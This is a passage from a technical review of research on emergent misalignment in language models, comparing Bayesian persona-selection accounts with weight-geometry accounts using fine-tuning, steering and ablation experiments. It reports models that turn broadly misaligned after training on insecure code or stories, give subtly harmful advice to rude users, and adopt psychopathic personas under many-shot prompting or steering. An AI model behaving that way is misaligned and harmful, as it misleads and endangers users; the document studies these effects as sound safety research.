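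If fine-tuning changed only the persona weights, telling the model whom to play should undo most of the effect. With nearly all the weight on the tour guide, the model should answer as the tour guide did before fine-tuning. But the answers changed a great deal. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, averaged 2.03 bits between the original and insecure variants and 0.57 bits between the original and secure variants.

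The answers also became less repeatable. Robustness, the inverse of the average spread across the ten repetitions, fell by 75% after training on insecure code. It also fell by 60% in the secure control, so most of the instability comes from fine-tuning in general. But when a secure model's repeated answers varied, they usually differed by one point, while the insecure models' answers often differed by two or more. The insecure version of GPT-4o gave answers spanning at least four of the five possible points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with two for the secure version and none for the original.

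By one measure, the characters moved apart, although "collapse" suggests that they became more alike. Susceptibility, the spread between different characters' average answers, rose by 70%. This is compatible with the other results, since characters who answer only 0 or 5 can have averages further apart than characters who use the whole scale. The damage therefore looks more like a loss of nuance than a merging of all the characters into one.

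A defender of the weights-only account could say that a malicious persona is playing the tour guide crudely. Costa and Vicente have some evidence against this. When they asked the original models to play toxic characters, the ratings for care and fairness dropped. In the models trained on insecure code, those ratings stayed high without any role-play. These models also showed no statistically detectable loss on a general knowledge test, and the GPT-4o version made no mistakes in 300 attempts at a simple lookup task with the same answer format. A general failure to follow instructions is therefore an unlikely explanation.

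Inside one of the Qwen models, they recorded the activations produced by 1,000 character descriptions and calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the activations vary in. The ratio is 10 if the variation is spread evenly over ten directions and 1 if it all lies along one. Moving every character the same distance toward malice doesn't change it. At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure model than in the original. The insecure and secure models differed by about 7 percentage points at that layer but by only half a point averaged over all 94 layers, and each model came from a single training run, so this is modest support for collapse. The questionnaires are stronger evidence that the personas change, and the secure control shows that they change even when nothing in the data is malicious.

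The two kinds of change may well occur together. To separate them, Costa and Vicente suggest fine-tuning on harmful data while training the model to keep its old questionnaire answers. If the Assistant still becomes misaligned, a change of persona weights may be enough to explain the misalignment.

### Traits that pass from one character to another

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an effect that we wouldn't expect from either new persona weights or damaged personas. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short synthetic stories in which one human character gives another advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice while still sounding friendly. In each training example, a user asked for a story and the Assistant wrote it, so the Assistant itself never sabotaged anyone.

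Another language model then played a user who wanted advice on everyday matters that were not in the stories. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when this user became rude, and in none when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

To find out which characters have the most influence, the researchers fine-tuned another model, Kimi-K2.6, on 4,000 stories about helpful characters and 4,000 about dismissive ones. In half of each set, someone tells the character not to do something. The helpful characters respond by talking about bees and the dismissive ones by talking about crows, and a second dataset swapped the animals. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. When a system prompt told the model to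 be dismissive, it picked up the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters'.

In a similar experiment with GPT-4.1, the stories differed only in the university named on objects such as a cup. The Assistant adopted the habits of characters from elite universities, such as Stanford, 49.6% of the time, and of those from less prestigious ones 21.7% of the time. This is the best-controlled comparison, because helpful and dismissive characters may differ in other ways.

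Under the mixture formula with fixed personas, the stories should have almost no effect. A helpful assistant and a malicious one would both write the story the user asked for, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. *Story Imprinting* makes a similar objection to the persona selection model, arguing that the stories contain no direct evidence about the Assistant and that pretraining is unlikely to have taught the network a coherent persona who talks about bees when told not to do something.

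The Bayesian account can accommodate this if the traits of each persona are also uncertain and similar personas tend to share them. A story about a helpful woman who talks about bees is then evidence about helpful people in general, including the Assistant. But the modeler needs a rule for how much evidence one character provides about another. *Story Imprinting* describes this as a similarity between the network's internal state in the story and its state in the chat, but doesn't specify how to calculate it. A modeler could fit such a rule to the helpful and dismissive characters, then test it on a held-out pair, such as helpers and polite characters who ask for help. The gap for that pair was much smaller, with about 30% for the helpers and 20% for the help-seekers.

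Language models wrote both these stories and the training pairs that worked for Vetter and colleagues, so ordinary human fiction may have less influence. The effect was also much weaker in a pretrained model when the researchers mixed the stories with data like that used in pretraining.

### A proposal for a formal account

A proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund argues that AI safety lacks both a formal definition of a persona and a specific theory of how models represent and apply personas. Its author plans to define personas by their observable behavior and persona selection as Bayesian updating during a conversation, then test this account in real language models. The project would also study "belief geometry", meaning how a network's beliefs about personas are arranged as points in its activation space.

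The author wrote that, as of July 29, 2026, preliminary results in a toy setting mostly agreed with the basic predictions, and planned to publish a paper by October. The proposal gives no data, so these claims are weak evidence so far. Starting with conversations is still sensible, because an experimenter can add one piece of evidence at a time without changing the network's weights, and other researchers have already fitted belief curves to such experiments.

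## Does the Bayesian account predict how examples and steering change a model's persona?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie, Liang and colleagues with first treating it as Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Pretraining documents tend to stay coherent over many sentences, so a network that predicts them well has to infer what kind of document it is reading. Given a prompt with examples, the network infers the hidden "concept" they share and continues accordingly. The inference is implicit because nobody trains the network to do it. Xie and colleagues built a small synthetic dataset with this structure and found that both transformers (the usual design for language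 models) and an older type of network learned in context after training on it. The order of the examples affected the results, and the networks sometimes did better with no examples than with a few.

If the concepts are personas, this is the mixture over personas again, with the prompt changing the persona weights.

### Adding examples and steering in log odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula that makes quantitative predictions. The formula also covers activation steering, in which an experimenter adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs. It gives the log odds between just two hypotheses, that the model is speaking as a target persona and that it isn't.

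The examples in the prompt are questions with the answers the persona would give. Earlier studies had found that later examples change a model's predictions less than the first ones do. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the nth example adds A/nᵅ to the log odds of the persona, where A is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. The first N examples together add approximately γN¹⁻ᵅ, with γ = A/(1 − α). If α is 0.5, four times as many examples provide twice as much evidence. They would provide four times as much if each answer that contradicts a hypothesis lowered its log likelihood by a fixed amount.

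For steering, they assume that the log odds are a linear function of the activations at some layer. Adding m copies of a fixed direction then changes the log odds by a·m, whatever the prompt contains. Because the change doesn't depend on the prompt, they interpret it as a change in the prior. The complete formula is

log odds = b + a·m + γN¹⁻ᵅ.

Here b is the log odds of the persona with no examples and no steering, m is the steering strength (negative for steering away from the persona), a is the effect of one unit of steering, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of their evidence, and α sets how quickly further examples lose force. If the persona always gives its own answers and the alternative never does, the probability of an answer that fits the persona is

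p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

A small increase in the log odds raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. The multiplier is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Since the log odds depend linearly on N¹⁻ᵅ, plotting p against N¹⁻ᵅ gives an S-shaped curve.

The midpoint is where the log odds are zero. Solving for N gives

N* = (−(b + a·m) / γ)^(1/(1 − α)),

as long as b + a·m is negative. (If it is positive, the persona is already the likelier hypothesis without any examples.) On the N¹⁻ᵅ axis, each unit of steering moves the midpoint left by a/γ without changing the shape of the curve.

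Suppose, with invented numbers, that b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the log odds are −6 + 2m + √N. Without steering, the midpoint is at √N = 6, or 36 examples. Steering one unit toward the persona lowers the midpoint to 16 examples, and steering two units lowers it to 4. Steering one unit away raises it to 64.

| Examples in the prompt | p with m = −1 | p with m = 0 | p with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
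| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

One unit of steering always adds 2 to the log odds, but its effect on behavior depends on how many examples are in the prompt. It raises p by less than two percentage points on an empty prompt, 38 points after 16 examples and about 10 after 64. Someone who tried the steering only on an empty prompt would conclude that it did almost nothing.

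### Testing the formula on personas

Bigelow and colleagues used five collections of statements, each for a different persona: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes that life has no meaning. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and it had to answer "yes" or "no". They put between 0 and 128 of these questions in the prompt, with the persona's answers, and measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to a new question. This resembles many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of examples of bad behavior gets a model to continue it.

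To find a steering direction, they subtracted the average activations under one kind of answer from those under the other. They added this direction at the single layer where it worked best, which was layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. For each persona and model, they tested every combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths, averaging each over 100 random prompts. They then fit the resulting 725 averages with four parameters, a, b, γ and α. One value of α has to fit every prompt length, so the discount is much more constrained than the free factor in the insecure-code example.

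They then left out about three neighboring steering strengths at a time, fitted the parameters to the rest and predicted the omitted results. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. For the midpoints N*, the correlations were 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 in Qwen and 0.97 in Gemma. The formula did somewhat worse, at 0.87, on traits the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science. It also worked on a task without personas, in which a model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news (0.96).

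These are very good results for four parameters, although the held-out test was fairly easy. Between −1 and 1, the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart. To predict the results at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to data that included the same persona and model at 0.3 and 0.7. Averaging those two curves would probably come close, but they didn't compare the formula with this baseline or with any other type of curve. Also, a correlation can be perfect even if every predicted probability is half the true one. Predicting the curve for a new persona or model would be a harder test, but the formula gives no way to calculate b or γ without first running the experiment.

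### Where steering stops working

In Llama-3.1-8B, the S-shaped response to steering held for strengths between −3 and 3 for the first three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Outside those ranges, the probability moved toward 50%, even after long prompts that would otherwise have made the persona's answer almost certain. If steering only added to the log odds, strong enough steering would instead bring the probability close to 0% or 100%. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that extreme steering pushes the activations outside the region where the linear assumption holds, but the formula has no term for where that region ends.

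Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The model may represent the belief nonlinearly, the method may have found a poor direction, or the model may not represent the persona at all. Any of these explanations would make the result consistent with the theory, but there is no evidence yet to distinguish between them.

A smaller experiment raises a related difficulty. If one direction represents the persona at every prompt length, it shouldn't matter whether the prompt used to extract it contains examples. But the direction changed abruptly after a single example, and directions extracted with examples had weaker effects once the researchers scaled the vectors to equal length. Bigelow and colleagues found this counterintuitive and have no explanation.

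### Reading the belief from hidden states

The answers are only indirect evidence of what the network represents. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* looked for the belief in the activations instead. It gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of 128 statements by one persona, followed by "Another statement about myself:", and averaged the activations at the end to get one point for each of three personas (psychopathic, interested in science and agreeable). It then gave the model shorter lists and expressed each resulting activation as a mixture of the three points, with coefficients that sum to 1.

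| Psychopathic statements in the prompt | Coefficient of the psychopathic persona |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 0.73 |
| 128 | 0.95 |

The first value has to be one third, because an empty list is the same for every persona. The last is close to 1 almost by design, because the reference points also come from lists of 128 statements. The values in between are the main finding. In lists of 32 that mixed psychopathic and scientific statements, the coefficient also rose almost in proportion to the share of psychopathic statements, so the model isn't simply switching from one persona to another.

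However, these coefficients don't follow the belief dynamics formula if we treat them as probabilities. The log odds rise by about 1.7 over the first 64 statements and by about 1.9 over the next 64. Under the formula, the second 64 can't add more than the first, because the evidence per example never increases. This is only weak evidence against the formula, because there are only three lists per persona and the reference points favor lists of 128. But it is a reason to treat the coefficient as a rough indicator of the belief rather than as a probability.

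The researchers also repeated the experiment with Bigelow and colleagues' yes-or-no questions. The coefficient correlated with the log odds of the persona's answer at 0.92 in Llama and 0.97 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both quantities rise as the prompt gets longer, so a fairly high correlation was likely anyway.

In a test on word tasks rather than personas, one of 12 pretrained models did not fit the same geometric picture. In the other 11, prompts for ordinary tasks, such as translating English into French, produced activations near the plane defined by the reference points, while prompts for odd variants of those tasks did not. In the exception, Gemma-3-4B, the plane accounted for 70% of the variation on the ordinary tasks, but also 41% on the odd ones and 38% on ordinary prose. This model's activations apparently share a large common component whatever the input. Gemma also had the highest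 typical accuracy of the twelve, so a model can do these tasks well without the clear separation seen in the others.

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, tracked how a model's beliefs changed as it processed ordinary text. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was. They also recorded its activations as it processed the same text without the question. A linear function of those activations predicted the ratings on unseen stories with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the activations contained information about the ratings even when the model wasn't asked for them.

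Steering the model toward sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Across pairs of emotions, the size of these side effects correlated at 0.65 with the distance between the emotions in a map of the model's ratings. The two-hypothesis formula cannot represent these side effects because it groups all alternatives to the target persona into one hypothesis. If personas have a similar geometry, steering toward one would also strengthen nearby personas, but *Stories in Space* covers only properties of stories.

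The direction that best predicted a rating also did not reliably change it when added at a single layer, because later layers cancelled the effect. The researchers had to add it across seven layers, whereas directions made from differences in average activations worked at one. Finding a belief in the activations therefore doesn't show that the network uses it in the way the reading suggests.

### Choosing a prompt by its effect on the posterior

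If a network continues text by averaging over hidden sources, we could use that to find prompts that produce a particular behavior. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, using small transformers trained on sequences of zeros and ones. Each training sequence came from a hidden source, either a coin with an unknown bias or a process in which each digit depends on the one before.

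First, they had the transformer generate 5,000 long sequences with no prompt. The frequencies in each sequence indicate which source the transformer was imitating, so together the sequences approximate its prior. Next, they scored each source by how often it produces the desired behavior. They then adjusted a distribution over prompts so that the posterior put more weight on high-scoring sources, and converted that distribution into an actual prompt. The search doesn't run the transformer, and the same 5,000 sequences work for any behavior.

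The new method had mixed results against a standard method that searches for prompts using the transformer's gradients. One task was to make the next four digits form balanced brackets, with 0 as an opening bracket and 1 as a closing one. On the process with memory, one version of the new method found the best possible six-digit prompt in all ten runs. With 50-digit prompts, the standard method succeeded 61% of the time and the new one about 2%.

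Baker and colleagues connect their method with the persona selection model, since a jailbreak that assigns the model a character can be seen as shifting the posterior toward that character. But they acknowledge that real transformers fit the assumption "at best loosely". Applying the method to personas would also require a way to identify which persona wrote each unprompted text, and a far larger set of possible sources than coins and two-state processes.

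### A posterior or a logistic curve?

The good fit in *Belief Dynamics* does not by itself show that the network computes a posterior. Apart from the exponent α, the formula is a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from several inputs. Any logistic regression can be described in Bayesian terms by calling its constant a prior and its other terms evidence. The labels in this formula are also partly a matter of choice, because a·m could be called a fixed piece of evidence instead of a change in the prior.

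The exponent also comes from earlier measurements of how models learn in context. Exact Bayesian updating on independent examples would give α = 0. The formula therefore combines a theory, in which prior and evidence add in log odds, with an empirical model in which each additional example adds less evidence.

Another problem is that averaging can produce a smooth S-shaped curve that no single prompt shows. If each prompt switched the model abruptly from its ordinary persona to the target one, but after a different number of examples, the average over 100 prompts would still be smooth. Bigelow and colleagues report that their formula fits averages better than the raw data, and compare this to findings that people can be closer to optimal on average than individually.

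The steering results are the best reply. A curve fitted to examples alone can't predict the effect of steering, whereas the Bayesian account predicts that the effects of examples and steering add in log odds, with the same value of a for every prompt length. Steering could instead have weakened as the number of examples grew, or worked only on certain prompts. A bias toward one word can't explain the result either. The persona answers "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, so a direction that only made "yes" more likely would make the persona's answer more likely on one half and less likely on the other.

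This supports the additive part of the theory, but additivity doesn't require the network to represent a posterior or any other probability. The log odds between "yes" and "no" are linear in a language model's final activations, so the effects of steering and examples will add in log odds if each contributes separately to those activations.

The hidden-state results are more informative in small networks, where the true posterior is known. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that transformers trained on data from a hidden process arranged their activations in the same intricate pattern as the correct beliefs about that process. *Task Vector Geometry* reports an intervention on small transformers trained on sequences from one of three biased dice. Mixture coefficients found in these transformers tracked the correct posterior. When the coefficients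 were replaced with randomly chosen ones, the outputs moved toward the predictions for the new mixture, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two fell from 0.11 to 0.03. So transformers can represent a posterior and use it, but the paper describes its evidence from pretrained language models as observational.

The small transformers learned a second way to predict. When the training data included a great many rare dice, they relied more on how often each face had appeared in the current sequence, which works even for dice they had never seen. This method can still be Bayesian, with a prior over all possible dice, but it doesn't select a die stored from training. A language model that reads 100 psychopathic answers might likewise learn the pattern from the prompt without selecting a psychopathic persona from pretraining.

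Some experiments could separate these explanations. All the examples in *Belief Dynamics* supported the target persona, so one experiment could add answers that contradict it. A posterior should move back by an amount that depends on how well those answers distinguish the hypotheses. Statements that only a psychopath would endorse should also shift it more than statements many people would endorse, but the formula gives every statement the same strength. And if examples change a belief about the persona, they should change the model's behavior in other tasks too, by amounts predictable from the yes-or-no answers.

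None of these experiments changed the model's weights. Fine-tuning could alter any of the four parameters, as well as how the persona behaves. Steering during fine-tuning, for example to remove a persona's direction, could also change what the model learns. If fine-tuning on insecure code only increases the prior of a malicious persona, then under the formula b should rise while γ and α stay the same, and the model should need fewer examples to adopt that persona. Fitting the curve before and after fine-tuning would test this.

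## Which mathematical models explain why narrow fine-tuning changes behavior broadly?

Fine-tuning a network on insecure code can also change its behavior on unrelated topics. According to the inference account, this happens because the examples change the network's belief about the author, which it uses on every topic. A rival account, which doesn't involve this belief, is that behaving badly everywhere may take a smaller change to the weights than behaving badly in one domain. Both accounts predict that narrow training will have broad effects, so experiments can distinguish them only by testing more specific predictions, such as what happens when the network can't represent the author.

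### Removing the persona during training

If a network infers an author, it must represent that author internally. In a study from July 2026, Nadaf looked for this representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran the same answer through the network under two other system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Since the words of the answer were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description. In each of four domains, the four strongest directions of difference define a persona subspace. The subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random subspaces of this size overlap by less than 0.001 on average.

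To remove a subspace, we subtract the part of each activation that lies in it:

h′ = h − UUᵀh.

Here h is the activation, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Nadaf applied this operation on every pass through the network while fine-tuning the model on bad advice. Another experiment added the persona directions to the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning.

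| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% when removing a random subspace |
| Add it to the activations of the original model | up to 45.4%, rising with the dose | 0.0% with nothing added |
| Remove it from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |

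The weight gradient is the set of slopes that tells training how to change each weight. Removing the subspace from it stops the trained matrices from learning to write along the persona directions, and this made almost no difference. One possible reason is that a matrix's output also depends on its input. If earlier layers change, a later matrix can write more along those directions even though its own weights never moved that way. (This experiment also trained fewer kinds of matrices than the first one, so its result is comparable only with its own control.)

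The persona directions therefore exist before harmful fine-tuning, and they can produce broad misalignment by themselves. Vetter and colleagues found something similar in four other open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature related to jailbreaks produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Steering with randomly chosen features had almost no effect. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the strongest features each caused a different kind of misbehavior, including megalomania and strict rules about gender, so a single variable for how malicious the author is would be too simple to describe Gemma 2 9B.

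### What the interventions leave undecided

Nadaf reads these results as support for the inference account, but removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Its score for giving such advice in the training domain fell from 0.90 to 0, so we can't tell whether the behavior would have spread without the persona directions. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment can't separate removing misalignment from removing the ability to represent a bad character. An intervention that stopped only the spread and left the bad advice in place would be more decisive, but none of the study's interventions did this.

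Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, which is another reason for doubt. If every misaligned answer depended on a belief stored in these directions, removing them should have brought the rate back to nearly zero. Either the remaining misalignment doesn't depend on these directions, or removing them works less well after fine-tuning.

The type of intervention also matters. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt removed persona directions in the same way at two other model sizes and found less misalignment in both. But when they subtracted a fixed amount of the persona direction during fine-tuning, misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 24% to 51%, in one run per condition. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the subtraction, since a network can learn to add a fixed amount back. Removal prevents this by deleting whatever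 the network adds.

Nadaf's best evidence that intent matters comes from the first step of training. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers more than the same code with a teaching request did. The difference was about 7% of the push that the two datasets had in common. Ordinary harmless chat data pushed it slightly more in that direction than insecure code did, so most of the push is unrelated to malice.

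We would also expect the other results in the table if no inference took place. Suppose the network already has a direction that affects bad behavior in many domains, and training uses it because it is convenient. Adding that direction would cause broad misalignment, and removing it would prevent some or all of the misalignment. Nadaf describes the accumulation account as not requiring a link between domains before training, but accumulation could just as well start from an existing link.

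### A cheaper solution

Soligo and colleagues argue in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) that broad misalignment is an easier solution than narrow misalignment. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues summarize the finding that harmful fine-tuning moves a model more easily toward general misalignment than toward misbehavior in a single domain.

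"Easier" could mean that the broad solution reaches a lower loss (the error that training minimizes) for the same amount of change to the weights, or that it needs a smaller change to reach the same loss. It could also mean that the broad solution is more stable, so that small random changes to the weights degrade it less.

A toy model with two features makes these meanings precise. It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from measurements of a language model. Let each training input have strength a on a shared feature, which is present in every domain, and strength b on a domain feature, which is present only in code. The amount of bad behavior is

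behavior = w₁a + w₂b.

Both weights start at zero, and training should bring the behavior to 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights do this. The pair with the smallest length is

w₁ = a / (a² + b²), w₂ = b / (a² + b²).

An input from another domain has strength a on the shared feature and zero on the domain feature, so the behavior there is

w₁a = a² / (a² + b²).

With a = 2 and b = 1, 0.8 of the behavior carries over to other domains, compared with 0.2 when a = 1 and b = 2. The behavior spreads because the shared feature is strong, so a small change to its weight has a large effect. Neither case involves any inference by the network.

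Gradient descent, the standard training method, finds this smallest pair even without a penalty on large weights. Each step changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error and the strength of its feature. With a = 2, b = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the first step gives weights of 0.2 and 0.1, so the behavior is 0.5 on code and 0.4 elsewhere. After the second step, the behavior is 0.75 on code and 0.6 elsewhere. The ratio of the behavior elsewhere to the behavior on code stays at 0.8 throughout training.

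We can also compare this solution with one that uses only the shared feature and one that uses only the domain feature:

| Solution for a = 2, b = 1 | w₁ | w₂ | Length of the weight change | Squared error if the length is limited to 0.4 | Behavior in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared feature only (broad) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Domain feature only (narrow) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0 |
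| Smallest change | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.8 |

The broad solution is half the length of the narrow one and has a ninth of the error when the length is limited. To get the narrow solution, we would have to add training examples of good behavior from other domains, which force w₁ to zero. With a = 1 and b = 2, the narrow solution is only about 12% longer than the shortest one, so spreading gains little.

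A linear model can't explain why the broad solution would be more stable under equal disturbances. Adding the same random disturbance to the weights of any solution in the table changes the behavior on code by the same amount, because the change depends only on the disturbance and the input. Any difference in stability has to come from the nonlinear parts of the network.

Some evidence suggests that broad misalignment takes little information to teach. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. Broad misalignment still emerged in many cases, even though the grader returned only a single score, which carries far less information than a written answer. They concluded that generalized misalignment is "easy to specify" and may draw on a representation the model already has. This is consistent with the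 shared feature in the toy model, but also with a persona learned in pretraining.

The shared component may have more than one cause. Vetter and colleagues mention an account by Minegishi and colleagues based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Training on data whose features lie close to toxic ones would then strengthen the toxic ones as well. In the toy model, this would also correspond to a large a.

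### How close is fine-tuning to linear?

A language model is very nonlinear, but small changes to its weights can still have nearly linear effects. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, approximate a fine-tuned model by

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where x is the input, θ₀ is the set of weights before fine-tuning, θ is the set after it, and ∇f lists how much the output would change per unit change in each weight. The approximation treats these slopes as constant.

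Under the approximation, how much training on one input affects another depends on the neural tangent kernel,

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

The kernel is large when the same weight changes would affect both outputs. In the toy model, the slopes are the feature strengths, so the kernel between a code input and an input from another domain is a², and the kernel of the code input with itself is a² + b². The share of the behavior that spreads is the first divided by the second, a²/(a² + b²). The argument also works for a real network without a single "shared feature", as long as it has weights that affect the output in both domains.

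Rahimi Afzal and colleagues show how to keep fine-tuning near this regime. They add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, which pulls the weights back toward their starting values. After training for a time t, the weights can then have moved by at most

C(1 − e^(−λt)) / λ,

where C grows with the initial error and with how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. However long training lasts, this never exceeds C/λ. Without the penalty, the limit is Ct, which keeps growing. Their limit on the gap between the real and the linearized model also depends on how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. The toy is therefore most plausible for short fine-tuning that starts with a small error and stays where the slopes are nearly constant.

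These results don't establish that ordinary harmful fine-tuning is linear. The theorems assume a squared error, whereas language models normally train on log probabilities. A strong penalty also makes the model learn the new task less well. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning doesn't always behave linearly.

Nadaf's experiments with several domains suggest that it doesn't here. Suppose we train the toy on four domains at once, each with its own domain feature, with a = 1 and b = 2. The smallest solution carries over 0.5 of the behavior to a fifth domain, up from 0.2 with one training domain, because training on all four changes the same shared weight. Nadaf regards this rise in spread with more domains as a prediction of the inference account, but it doesn't require inference. However, the toy also predicts even more spread, 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, if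 we train four separate models and add their weight changes together.

Nadaf found the opposite. Training on four domains together raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 128.2, while adding four separate weight changes raised it by 115.6. This is evidence against the linear toy model, but less clearly against every account without an author. Training on harmless data from four domains also raised it by 115.2, so most of the effect isn't specific to bad data. Joint training's advantage over adding the weight changes also reversed when Nadaf subtracted the rise in the log probability of aligned answers.

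The toy model also predicts that behavior in other domains stays at a fixed fraction of behavior in the training domain. In the DeepSeek run on insecure code, the model had learned 93% of the coding skill before its alignment changed noticeably. That contradicts the toy model if we measure behavior by rates. The fraction might still be fixed in log odds, because misaligned answers start out so improbable that their log odds can rise a lot without visibly changing their rate.

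### Sudden changes during training

Physicists describe an abrupt change of state with an order parameter, a quantity that is close to zero on one side of the transition and clearly above zero on the other. For a magnet, the order parameter is the magnetization, which disappears above a certain temperature. For fine-tuning, we could use the share of misaligned answers after each training step and place the transition at the step where that share rises fastest.

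A signal that takes less compute is the gradient norm, the overall size of the weight gradient. It peaks at steps where the training data push the weights unusually hard. Arnold and Lörch (2025) compared such signals with behavior during harmful fine-tuning. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) reports that they found the behavior changes well after the gradient norm peaks.

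A delay of this kind doesn't need a special mechanism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log odds of a misaligned answer start at −6, then rise by 1 at the first step, by 2 at the second and by 1 at each later step. The log odds rise most at the second step, but the probability of a misaligned answer is still only about 5% after it. The probability reaches 50% at the fifth step and rises fastest at the fifth and sixth. Any account in which training adds steadily to the log odds, whether through evidence about an author or through a shared feature, can produce a delay followed by a sharp rise.

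An experimenter would have to find a jump in the log odds themselves or in an internal quantity to show that something abrupt happens inside the network. Wang and colleagues report that their toxic persona feature sometimes signals misalignment before any appears in sampled answers, which suggests the internal change can begin earlier than the visible one. Nadaf's log-probability measure also moved early, and the forecast made from the first training step was already accurate at step 20. But the models in that experiment, which Nadaf fine-tuned on code, gave misaligned answers at most 8% of the time, so they may not have gone through the transition that larger models do.

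A peak in the gradient norm may also just mean that the latest examples don't fit what the model has learned so far. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The gradient norm spiked at about steps 700 and 1,400, when the data changed. In an ordinary run, with one kind of data throughout, this explanation would apply mainly to the start.

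Order parameters describe when and how sharply behavior changes, but they don't explain why the change is broad. They are compatible with either account, and their main use here is to provide a curve for both to predict.

### Small worlds without authors

It is too expensive to vary what a real language model learns in pretraining and rerun the experiment, so Askin and colleagues did this with a small network and synthetic data. The data is built from "steps", which play the role of ideas. Each step has its own small grammar that generates short strings of tokens, so the same step can appear in different forms, as an idea can be expressed in different words. A domain is a set of 16 steps with probabilities for moving from one to another. A prompt is a task label followed by a random walk through three to six of these steps.

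A task is a rule for choosing which steps of the walk to repeat in the answer. Each task has two variants, which Askin and colleagues call aligned and misaligned, although neither is better or worse. In the simplest task, the aligned variant repeats the last step and the misaligned variant repeats the first.

Researchers pretrained a network with the GPT-2 small architecture on both variants in every domain, then trained it further to give the first variant everywhere. Finally, they fine-tuned it for eight or ten steps on the second variant of one task in one domain and measured how often it gave second variants elsewhere.

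The change spread widely when the network was fine-tuned in one of a world's five domains, on a task about which steps occur once and which repeat. On that task, second-variant answers rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one with almost no similarity to the training domain. They rose by 59 to 78 points on a task about the most and least frequent steps, but hardly rose on a task about majority and minority steps.

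Nothing in this world has intentions, so a narrow change can spread without a malicious author. The spread depends more on what the tasks have in common than on their topic, as we would expect if it depends on shared computations. A defender of the inference account could reply that the network learned a general switch between variants when further training favored the first variant of every task. That is possible, but such a switch would have little to do with authors or characters.

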